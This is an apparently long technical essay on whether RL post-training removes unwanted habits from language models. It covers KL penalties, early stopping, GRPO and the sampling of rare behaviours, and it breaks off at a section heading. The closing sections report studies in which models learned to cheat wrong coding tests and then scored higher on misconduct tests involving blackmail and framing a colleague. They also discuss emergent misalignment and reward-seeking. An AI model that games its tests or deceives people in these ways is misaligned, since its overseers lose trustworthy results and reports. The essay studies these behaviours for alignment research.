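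This result shows that convergence guarantees don't rule out exponential training time, but it doesn't show that training usually takes that long. Li and colleagues designed the problem to be hard, and they note that a variant called natural policy gradient avoids the exponential time. They also describe Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models, as based on a form of natural policy gradient.

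### When stopping early equals a KL penalty

Natural policy gradient corrects for the way a logit's effect on behaviour shrinks near 0% and 100%. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that it reduces to multiplicative weights, which multiplies each option's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the total to one. The log-odds of choosing the cupcake fall by $\eta\Delta$ at every update, however rare the habit is. With $\eta\Delta = 1$, reducing the probability from 50% to 10% takes 2.2 updates, from 10% to 1% takes 2.4, and from 1% to 0.1% takes 2.3.

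If the rewards stay fixed, $T$ such updates multiply each starting probability by $e^{\eta T r}$:

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\eta T r(y)}$$

The KL-penalised optimum has the same form, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $e^{\eta T r}$. So stopping after $T$ updates gives exactly the optimum of a run with a KL penalty of strength

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\eta T}$$

and the starting model as the reference. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten updates correspond to $\beta = 1$ and leave the coin model's cupcake rate at 8.4%. A hundred correspond to $\beta = 0.1$ and leave about 0.001%. In this ideal case, early stopping and a KL penalty are the same limit, and everything the penalty preserves or fails to preserve applies to early stopping too.

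*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) helps explain why. Each multiplicative update maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and many small updates of this kind add up to one large update with a weaker penalty. Similar results exist outside RL. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) connects early stopping to penalties for a broad class of well-behaved optimisation problems, and *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the idea, as a rough approximation, to fine-tuning language models.

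Under plain policy gradient, the match breaks down because the equivalent KL penalty depends on how common a habit was at the start. With a reward gap of 1, a habit that began at 20% falls to about 1% after 100 units of time, as it would under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.31$. In the same run, a habit that began at 1% falls only to 0.5%, which corresponds to $\beta = 1.45$. Rarity therefore protects a habit from removal in a short run of plain policy gradient, though not at the KL-penalised optimum.

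The final proportions of behaviours that earn equal reward also depend on whether training uses a KL penalty. The penalty keeps their ratio fixed, as with honest derivation and the shortcut in the earlier maths example. Under plain policy gradient, the behaviour that starts out more common becomes more dominant, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* includes a proof of this. If honest derivation, the shortcut and wrong answers each have their own logit, then by the time wrong answers are down to 1%, the shortcut is down to about 4%. The shortcut declines only because it started out rarer than honest derivation, so reversing their starting rates would have made honest derivation decline instead.

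When training estimates gradients from sampled outputs instead of computing them exactly, the outcome also depends on chance. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different dominant behaviours, depending on which outputs were sampled in the first few updates. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

### Tests of the equivalence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the best-known evidence on real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, trained language models against the proxies, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

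"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that when the KL penalty was varied, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given distance. The paper describes the effect as akin to early stopping, and warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the step size). By contrast, Lambert's textbook says that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, though it may take more updates to reach that distance.

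Later experiments count against a full equivalence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run. If a penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, adding one should have made no difference. But the largest model beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one, and the two smaller models also did better with it. (They tuned the strength of the penalty, and a run without one has no such setting to tune, which may explain part of the gap.)

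In theory, a run that replaces its reference model with the current model after each of several stages should reach the same optimum as a single run with a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also tested this, comparing five stages at $\beta = 0.3$ with a single run at $\beta = 0.06$. Both reached similar scores on the reward model used in training, as the theory predicts, but the staged run scored much higher on the gold model.

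The equivalence therefore seems to hold fairly well for the reward that training maximises and less well for everything else. It should be a reasonable guide for the coin model, whose reward registers every cupcake. Two runs that are equivalent in theory could still differ in dispositions that the reward doesn't measure. None of these experiments tracked an individual disposition, so applying their results to residual rates is an extrapolation.

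### Why developers stop early

A training run may end because computing power is limited or because more training can make the model worse. At some point, further gains in a reward model's score come from exploiting the reward model's errors. This is called over-optimisation, and Lambert considers it unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model.

Gao and colleagues measured its shape. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

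$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Without a penalty, they found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to that number. If both patterns hold, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would throw away everything it had gained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model.

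Training without a restraint such as a KL penalty can severely damage a model. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small language model graded another model's answers to school maths problems. The model in training got 37.5% of test problems right at the start, 55.5% after training with a KL penalty, and 1.9% after training without any such restraint. In similar runs, models fooled the grader by adding brackets and invented HTML tags. A penalty also has limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the model stayed near its starting point.

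So developers have good reason to stop when a held-out measure peaks. But a habit that appears on few prompts hardly affects such a measure, so the peak may come while the cupcake habit is still at 15% or after it has fallen to 0.1%. A longer run would remove more of the habit but might add new faults that the flawed reward encourages.

Stopping training early can also preserve a good disposition. Geodesic simulated a model that can either do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns full reward. Faithful work is the divergent disposition here, because it earns less reward on average than cheating. When cheating started out rare enough, training first increased faithful work, because the model tried it more often than cheating. The model shifted to cheating only after many more updates.

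### Groups in which every output scores the same

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards also affects how fast a habit fades. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs in a group are correct, the size of the update is proportional to

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

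which is the standard deviation itself. An evenly split group produces the largest update, and a unanimous group produces none.

In very large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where plain policy gradient has $p(1-p)$. At a rate of 1% that is about ten times as large. The cupcake rate then falls at a speed proportional to $p^{3/2}$ when it is small, instead of $p^2$. Actual groups are often as small as eight, though, and the advantage shrinks once most of them contain no cupcake at all. Using Bay and Yearick's exact average for groups of eight, the times compare as follows, with $\eta$ and $\Delta$ both set to 1:

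| Fall in the rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Multiplicative updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 10% to 1% | 95 | 14 | 37 | 2.4 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 905 | 43 | 343 | 2.3 |

Developers choose different step sizes for different algorithms, so the useful comparison is within each column. With groups of eight, GRPO starts well ahead of plain policy gradient, but by the last row it slows almost as sharply as plain policy gradient does.

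Dividing by the standard deviation also helps training correct small faults. If taking the cupcake or the coin is the only thing that changes the reward on a prompt, the size of the reward gap cancels out, so a habit that lowers reward by a hundredth of a point gets the same correction as one that lowers it by a full point. If other features of the output also affect the reward, they dominate the standard deviation, and a small gap still produces only a small correction.

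If a fraction $p$ of outputs are divergent, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs is unanimous is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For the coin model with groups of eight, this chance is 17% at the start, 92% when the divergent rate has fallen to 1%, and over 99% when it has fallen to 0.1%. It is also 92% when the divergent rate is 99%, because nearly every group then contains eight divergent outputs and no better output to reinforce. At least one experimental GRPO run has failed to remove a dominant misbehaviour. Bay and Yearick estimate from measured success rates on about 216,000 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

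*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this loss of signal *advantage collapse* and notes that the usual training curves look stable while it happens. The loss is harmless for the answers in a group where all eight are correct, but the stable curves also hide that training has almost stopped acting on a rare habit.

A KL penalty keeps acting in unanimous groups. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the update is exactly zero in such a group, which leaves only the penalty, and this pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. For the coin model at $\beta = 0.1$, the GRPO formula for very large groups gave a final cupcake rate of 0.04%. With the exact average for groups of eight, the reward and the penalty balance at about 0.7%, almost twenty times as high.

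One remedy, used by the DAPO algorithm, is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until there are enough mixed ones. This makes each update more useful but doesn't reduce the sampling needed to find mixed groups. At a cupcake rate of 0.1%, the model has to produce about 125 groups, or 1,000 outputs, to get one mixed group.

### Behaviour that training never samples

It helps to think of a training run as having a budget of samples as well as of updates. If a behaviour occurs at rate $q$ and the run draws $M$ samples, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is

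$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-Mq}$$

A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million outputs has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a training run of ten million samples. If people then use the model a billion times, they should expect about ten cases. Even a perfect reward could not have penalised the behaviour, however disastrous, if it never appeared in training. For a 95% chance of sampling a behaviour at least once, a run needs about $3/q$ samples, where $q$ is the behaviour's probability per output. Here that is 300 million.

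Only samples from prompts where the behaviour could occur count. If one prompt in a thousand offers a cupcake, ten million samples contain 10,000 opportunities to take one. A model that takes a cupcake at one in 10,000 opportunities then has a 37% chance of never taking one in those samples. Sampling the behaviour once doesn't remove the habit either. In a GRPO group of eight, a single cupcake receives a strongly negative advantage of $-2.65$, but this produces only one update.

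A single value of $q$ also doesn't show how much the probability varies between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of many prompts would elicit a given unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that looked safe after one try had a small but real probability of producing it, and much of the risk came from a few prompts with the highest probabilities. To estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts, they took the ten highest in a small test set, transformed them so they should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line.

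Jones and colleagues used 900 test prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They warn that a forecast can depend heavily on which prompts are in the test set. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in actual use.

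So a behaviour with an overall rate of one in 100 million might be that rare on every prompt, in which case training will hardly affect it directly, or it might occur 10% of the time on one prompt in ten million. A developer who found prompts of the second kind and added more of them to the training data would find the behaviour easy to remove, since even plain policy gradient works fairly quickly at a rate of 10%. Developers can use the forecasting method to infer that such prompts probably exist, but only for behaviours they have already thought to measure.

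### Whether updates on similar cases help

The sampling argument is weakened by treating each behaviour on each prompt as a separate quantity, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that has learned to leave cupcakes alone in a thousand rooms may also leave them alone in a room it has never seen. If so, training could correct a behaviour without sampling it.

*Physics of RL*, a post, uses a toy model to study when RL makes models reason about their own reward. The toy model sorts attempts at a task into those that include such reasoning (reward-seeking) and those that don't. For each kind of task, it tracks how often the trained model seeks reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs when it doesn't. Each of these quantities has a *learnability*, which sets how quickly training changes it, and a *transfer* term, which sets how much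 a change on one kind of task carries over to another. The transferred changes add up.

The same transfer rule applies to cupcakes. Suppose training covers ten kinds of room and lowers the cupcake rate in each from 20% to 0.1%. An eleventh kind, absent from training, also starts at 20%. If a tenth of the change in log-odds from training in one kind of room carries over to every other kind, the rate in the eleventh falls to about 1.4%. If only a hundredth carries over, it falls to 13%. With the same weak transfer but a hundred kinds of room in training, it falls to 1.5%, so variety in the training data can make up for weak transfer.

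Direct updates slow down as a behaviour becomes rare, but updates that carry over from more common behaviours don't, because they shift the rare behaviour's log-odds directly. With ten kinds of room and the stronger transfer, the log-odds in the unseen room fall by 2.9. The same shift would reduce a behaviour's rate from one in 100 million outputs to about one in 1.8 billion. A billion uses would then produce about half a case on average, instead of ten.

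This is a good reply to the sampling argument, but it depends on two conditions. First, the similar cases must be common enough for training to correct them, and once corrected, they stop producing updates that could carry over. Second, the unseen behaviour must share a cause with the corrected cases. Weakening a general attraction to gold things in one room should also weaken it in others, but little carries over if the model learns only about particular rooms, or if the unseen behaviour has an unrelated cause.

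The disposition that carries over may also differ from the wanted one. The main result of *Physics of RL* is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, provided reward-seeking gives the model an advantage and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for this to happen, but in the simulations enough variety makes up for a very low starting rate. A model that leaves cupcakes alone because it reasons about what will be scored might leave them alone in every room where it expects a score and nowhere else.

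These results all come from equations and simulations, and the post advises against taking the details too seriously. It assumes, among other things, that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward does not also get better at it when it does think about reward. The post proposes testing the idea on language models trained to have known rates of reward-seeking, so that experimenters could measure this transfer directly.

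## How far real post-training moves a model

Most published post-training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use a tiny KL penalty or none at all, so they mostly don't hold the model tightly in place. Whether they are too short to remove a divergent disposition depends on which reward is correcting it. The removal argument would be in doubt if real post-training were both short and tightly constrained by the standards of the earlier calculations.

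### The penalty in published recipes

The description does fit the earliest work on training language models from human preferences. *Lecture 10* describes how researchers in 2019 set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ to reach it. The controller raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. A rule like this limits the total distance, because the penalty keeps growing until the model moves back to the target.

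Later developers mostly chose a small, fixed $\beta$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a $\beta$ of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Under the exponential rule, a habit would then survive at a noticeable rate only if it lowered reward by no more than a few thousandths of a point. The GRPO formula of Vojnovic and Yun predicts weaker suppression, but it still puts the coin model's cupcake rate at about one in 25 million.

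Many newer recipes have no KL penalty. According to *Lecture 10*, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes RL without the penalty ($\beta = 0$) as a common approach for tasks with checkable answers, and cites ScaleRL, a study of how RL improves with more compute, as an example. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also sets $\beta$ to zero, following the DAPO recipe, and so does *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from penalties of different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work best for maths.

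| Recipe | KL penalty | Length of the RL run |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | $\beta = 0.001$, reference model replaced every 400 steps | 10,400 steps |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain | "Thousands of steps" |
| *DeepTool* | None | At most 1,000 steps |
| Mittal and colleagues | None in the main comparison | 500 or 1,000 steps |
| *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* | None | About one pass over the data |

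Developers drop the penalty mainly because it slows learning. When Mittal and colleagues varied its strength on maths problems, weaker penalties gave better and more stable results. The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, however, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they settled on no penalty ($\beta = 0$) (*Lecture 10*).

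Some evidence points the other way. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. But those models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier model to stay close to. The penalty that helped them measured distance from the version of the model that had just produced the training samples.

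*Lecture 10* explains that agents now take long sequences of actions, and that the model being updated can drift from the version that generated them. Developers therefore increasingly discard updates where the two versions differ too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, for example, describes a training method that ignores a badly scored output if the current model has already become much less likely to produce it. This could skip some corrections to a cupcake habit, but the comparison restarts with each new batch of samples, so it does not limit how far the model can move over a whole run.

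*DeepSeek-V3.2* also corrects the KL penalty. The usual GRPO estimator gave very large weights to sampled tokens that the trained model had made much rarer than they were in the reference model, so the penalty acted most strongly on behaviour that training had almost removed. The corrected version follows the gradient of the ordinary KL divergence. The recipe also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Both changes bring the algorithm closer to the objective with the exponential solution, which leaves fewer cupcakes when $\beta$ is small. However, the second change can also make rare habits harder to remove, because dividing by the standard deviation helped GRPO act on them.

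### When the reference model moves too

R1-Zero had a penalty, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. In theory, as in the staged runs of Ackermann and colleagues, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty. If the reward stays fixed and each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies each output's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. After $K$ rounds,

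$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{K r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model is refreshed after each round, $K$ rounds with penalty strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single round with strength $\beta/K$. At $\beta = 1$, the coin model's cupcake rate goes from 20% to 8.4% after one round, 3.3% after two and about 0.001% after ten. The penalty limits how far the model can move in each round, but its distance from the original model can keep growing with more rounds.

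R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amount to 26 such rounds of 400 steps. If each round had reached its optimum, the whole run would have been equivalent to a single round with $\beta$ of about 0.00004. The rounds almost certainly fell short of their optima. With a reward gap of one point and $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum is 1,000 units of log-odds away, much further than 400 small updates are likely to move a model. So for any habit with a sizeable reward gap, the number of updates probably limited how far R1-Zero moved, and the penalty hardly mattered.

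Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how far real training falls short of the ideal. They trained a language model to choose the next item in a simple task, either one of eight safety tests or a neighbouring step in a twelve-step physics problem. They ran eight rounds with $\beta = 0.375$, refreshing the reference model between rounds. In theory, the final model should have behaved as if $\beta$ were 0.047. Its choices instead fitted a $\beta$ about three times as large for the safety tests and three and a half times as large for the physics steps, which means the eight rounds moved the model about as far as two or three ideal rounds would have.

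Even so, the exponential formula described the direction of the changes fairly well. With that one scaling factor fitted to each task, the predicted changes in individual choice probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. These tasks are small and artificial, with known rewards, so they are a good test of the mathematics but a weak guide to how far a large production run falls short.

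ProRL, a project at the chipmaker Nvidia to train small reasoning models for unusually long, also combined a KL penalty with resets of the reference model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and changes what the KL term refers to. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists with GRPO for areas such as maths and coding. A single model then learns to imitate more than ten of them on text that it writes itself, by minimising

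$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This stage replaces the RL on mixed tasks that earlier DeepSeek models went through at the end.

The KL divergence here pulls the model towards its teachers and away from its own starting point. If one specialist has all the weight on a given prompt, the student minimizes the divergence by copying that specialist. If RL had reduced the specialist's cupcake habit to 0.1%, the student's target would also be 0.1%, even if the student began this stage at 20%. Imitation would not push the rate any lower. How much of the habit survives therefore depends on how thoroughly developers trained the specialist that covers the prompt.

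### How long the runs last

R1-Zero's run was not short by the standards of the earlier calculations, since it generated about 5.3 million outputs, 16 for each of 32 questions at every step. By the $3/q$ rule, a behaviour that occurs in one output in 1.8 million would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That increase requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.96 nats per problem, while removing a 20% cupcake habit takes 0.22. On the kind of problem it trained on, R1-Zero therefore moved much further than losing such a habit would have required.

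DeepSeek counted how often the model used the word "wait" while checking its own reasoning. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. So a long run can make a rare behaviour common, as well as finish removing whatever training was already removing.

The total number of outputs is a poor guide to how much training any one kind of input gets. R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so the typical question came up once or twice. If one question in a thousand offered a cupcake, the run would have contained about 333 groups of outputs in which the model could take one. If the model chose the cupcake 20% of the time, 97% of those groups would include both coins and cupcakes, so training could often compare the two. If the rate had already fallen to 0.1%, only about five of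 the 333 groups would include any cupcakes.

Training length also varies a lot between rewards. R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, went through a second RL stage of 1,700 steps, but only the last 400 included general instructions and rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek found that training longer on these rewards could lead to over-optimisation, which it calls reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

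This matters for the removal argument because checking whether a sum is right doesn't reveal many of the dispositions people worry about, such as flattery or a willingness to mislead. If batches stayed the same size as before, the 400 steps produced about 205,000 outputs, only some of which answered general instructions. R1's RL was therefore short for dispositions that only a learned reward can detect.

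Smaller research projects train for less time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares the resources such projects use, describes one recipe with about 100 GRPO steps. Each step uses 1,024 prompts with 8 outputs per prompt, for a total of roughly 820,000 outputs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains models to plan trips with five passes over 1,000 examples and 8 outputs per example, or 40,000 outputs in all. Some projects train for much longer. *DeepSearch* (2025) lists ProRL's first model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at 2,000 steps and 16,000 hours of GPU time.

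The rules for ending a run are based on overall performance. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* uses a fixed budget, and performance had largely stabilised by the end of it. The trip-planning project keeps the version of the model that scores best on 180 validation cases. A habit that appeared in 0.1% of outputs would have an 84% chance of not appearing in a single pass through those cases, so the choice of version would hardly depend on whether the model still had the habit.

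### What developers leave out

For their strongest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish $\beta$, the number of RL updates, the rule for ending a run or the share of computing power that goes to RL. The recipes above come from developers who release their weights and from academic groups, so applying them to the most capable models involves some guesswork. Those models probably get more RL than these recipes use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists too little computing power in post-training as one reason why open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks.

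Open developers also omit details. In its account of post-training, *DeepSeek-V4* says that the specialists' settings stay close to those of earlier models, but doesn't give $\beta$ or the number of steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) argues that papers should report the total computation used in RL and how it is divided between model size, sampling, updates and scoring. That breakdown would help here too, because two runs with the same total can differ greatly in how many times they correct a habit.

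### Why RL can stay close without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes catastrophic forgetting possible, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones. In experiments, though, models trained with RL and no penalty have forgotten surprisingly little.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in a simulator. The RL reward depended only on success at the task, with no KL penalty. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which tested abilities such as common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and programming.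 The models trained by RL kept almost the same scores on these benchmarks as they improved at the new task. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities, especially when the new task was maths.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to train to convergence. They first taught a small network to label images of digits and clothes. They then trained it only to say whether a digit was even or odd, counting any even label as correct for any even digit. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at labeling clothes. Across both training methods, the KL divergence between the original and final models on the digit task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71.

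The KL divergence that best predicted forgetting weights outputs by how often the original model produced them, so it rises steeply when a model drops an old behaviour. The usual penalty uses the reverse direction. Reducing the cupcake habit from 20% to 0.1% gives 0.88 nats on the first measure and 0.22 on the usual one. In the toy problem, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

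RL stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, which differed in whether the outputs came from the model and whether training also used wrong answers. Only the source of the outputs mattered much. Supervised fine-tuning can stay just as close if it has the right examples. In the toy problem, it forgot even less than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original model's answers.

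Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical argument covers rewards of 0 or 1. If a model samples many outputs and keeps only the correct ones, the proportions among the correct outputs stay the same. As with the cupcake habit, this removes all failures with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They show that policy gradient amounts to filtering outputs in this way and then moving the model towards the result. They prove that repeating these two steps leads to the closest model that solves the task, if the set of possible models has a suitable shape. They note that real neural networks don't in general have that shape, so they may not converge exactly.

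The proof also requires each round to fit the filtered outputs exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. In practice, small policy-gradient steps need not do this. In the earlier maths example, the always-correct model closest to the starting model would keep using the shortcut, but plain policy gradient makes the shortcut rare. The trained model still stays fairly close to where it started. When wrong answers are down to 1%, it is about 1.02 nats away, compared with 0.86 for the closest model with equally few wrong answers.

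### Small changes to the weights

Closeness can also be measured in the model's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues argued that RL changes only a small subset of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. If that were right, it might seem to explain how old dispositions survive RL, since most of the original parameters would be unchanged.

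Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to rounding. Their training stored numbers in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase an update that changes a parameter by less than a few tenths of a percent. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse. This is strong evidence about their models, but it doesn't show that every reported case has the same cause.

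A sparse update is weak evidence that a disposition survived, because changing a few parameters can alter behaviour a great deal. Many parameters can also change with little visible effect. In the toy problem, three measures of how far the parameters had moved predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. Offering the model cupcakes is therefore a better test of whether the cupcake habit has survived than counting changed weights.

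### What staying close preserves

The theorem in *RL's Razor* concerns the closest model to the original *that solves the task*, so it doesn't show that a model's original dispositions mostly survive RL. If taking a cupcake counts as failure, no model that takes cupcakes solves the task perfectly. The closest perfect model leaves the cupcake every time and is otherwise unchanged. For this disposition, the theorem supports the removal argument, provided that training gets close enough to the end.

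Suppose RL trains the same model only on algebra. The solution doesn't require the cupcake habit to change, and the finding that RL has little effect on unrelated abilities suggests the model will still take the cupcake about 20% of the time. But premise 1 fails here, so the removal argument doesn't apply.

The fact that a model stays close to its starting point therefore gives little support to the claim that divergent dispositions survive training. It is better evidence about dispositions that training doesn't penalize, but it is still indirect, because the experiments measured abilities, and an average benchmark score can stay flat while a particular habit changes. The $R^2$ of 0.71 applies to how much a model forgets overall and doesn't show what it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern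 holds for the largest models.

Closeness could matter indirectly, by keeping corrections narrow. A method that disturbs unrelated behaviour so little might remove the cupcake habit only in the rooms where the model trains. *RL's Razor* doesn't test this. Testing it would require training away a habit in some situations and measuring it in related ones.

### Budgets are growing

RL is taking up a larger share of training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or about 0.2% as many. DeepSeek then used 147,000 GPU-hours, equal to about 5.5% of the pretraining total, to produce R1-Zero and R1 from the V3 base model. Most of those hours went to R1-Zero. The later stages that produced R1 itself, including data preparation, took the equivalent of 1.7% of the pretraining total. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, post-training compute exceeds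 10% of pretraining compute.

There are reasons to expect this to continue. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rises from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. These models are tiny, and performance changes little near the best split, but the upward trend is robust. *DeepSearch* argues against simply training for longer and improves models faster by searching more systematically for good solutions. Such a method could also find better alternatives to a dominant bad habit, which ordinary sampling rarely does.

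Under plain policy gradient, the rate of a rare habit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. If the whole fifty-fold increase in computation from V3 to V3.2 had gone into more updates on the same prompts, a habit that would otherwise have remained at 0.1% would have fallen to about 0.002%. In practice, much of the extra computation goes elsewhere. R1-Zero's maximum output length doubled partway through its run, and Wilhelm notes that under a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer updates or fewer samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports adding more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents. More variety exposes more dispositions to correction but leaves fewer updates for each.

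Training is also easiest to extend where the reward is hard to exploit. A developer can run maths training for thousands of steps, but DeepSeek used R1's learned preference rewards for only 400 because longer training made results worse. *DeepSeek-V4* tries to address this by having the model judge outputs against written criteria and training its judgement with RL as well. If such judges prove reliable, developers could also train against flattery or deception for much longer. Until then, larger budgets strengthen the removal argument mostly for faults that an automatic check can detect, and less for those that only a learned judge could.

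## Which dispositions the starting model supplies

The calculations so far have taken the coin model's 20% cupcake habit as given. Where the habit came from also matters, because a KL penalty protects a habit only if the reference model already has it.

### Three origins

A model can acquire a divergent disposition from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or RL. Pretraining text contains much flattery, evasion and deceit, as well as stories about AI systems that deceive people, and a model that learns to continue such text can learn to behave the same way.

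Supervised fine-tuning can add unintended habits. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code without saying it was insecure led to harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

RL can also produce divergent dispositions, even if nobody is trying to corrupt the model. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) finds that ordinary task feedback can reinforce rule violations even when the task states the rules. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. After 24 updates, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time. Their average misconduct score also rose on separate tests, which included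 blackmail and framing a colleague.

Cheating earned the most reward in those runs, so it was not a divergent disposition. It would become one if the developers fixed the tests and kept training. Similarly, if a model learned a taste for gold things while its RL contained only coins, that taste would become divergent once the RL also included cupcakes.

A habit that first develops in RL usually exists beforehand at a low rate, because RL reinforces only what the model samples.

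### What each reference model protects

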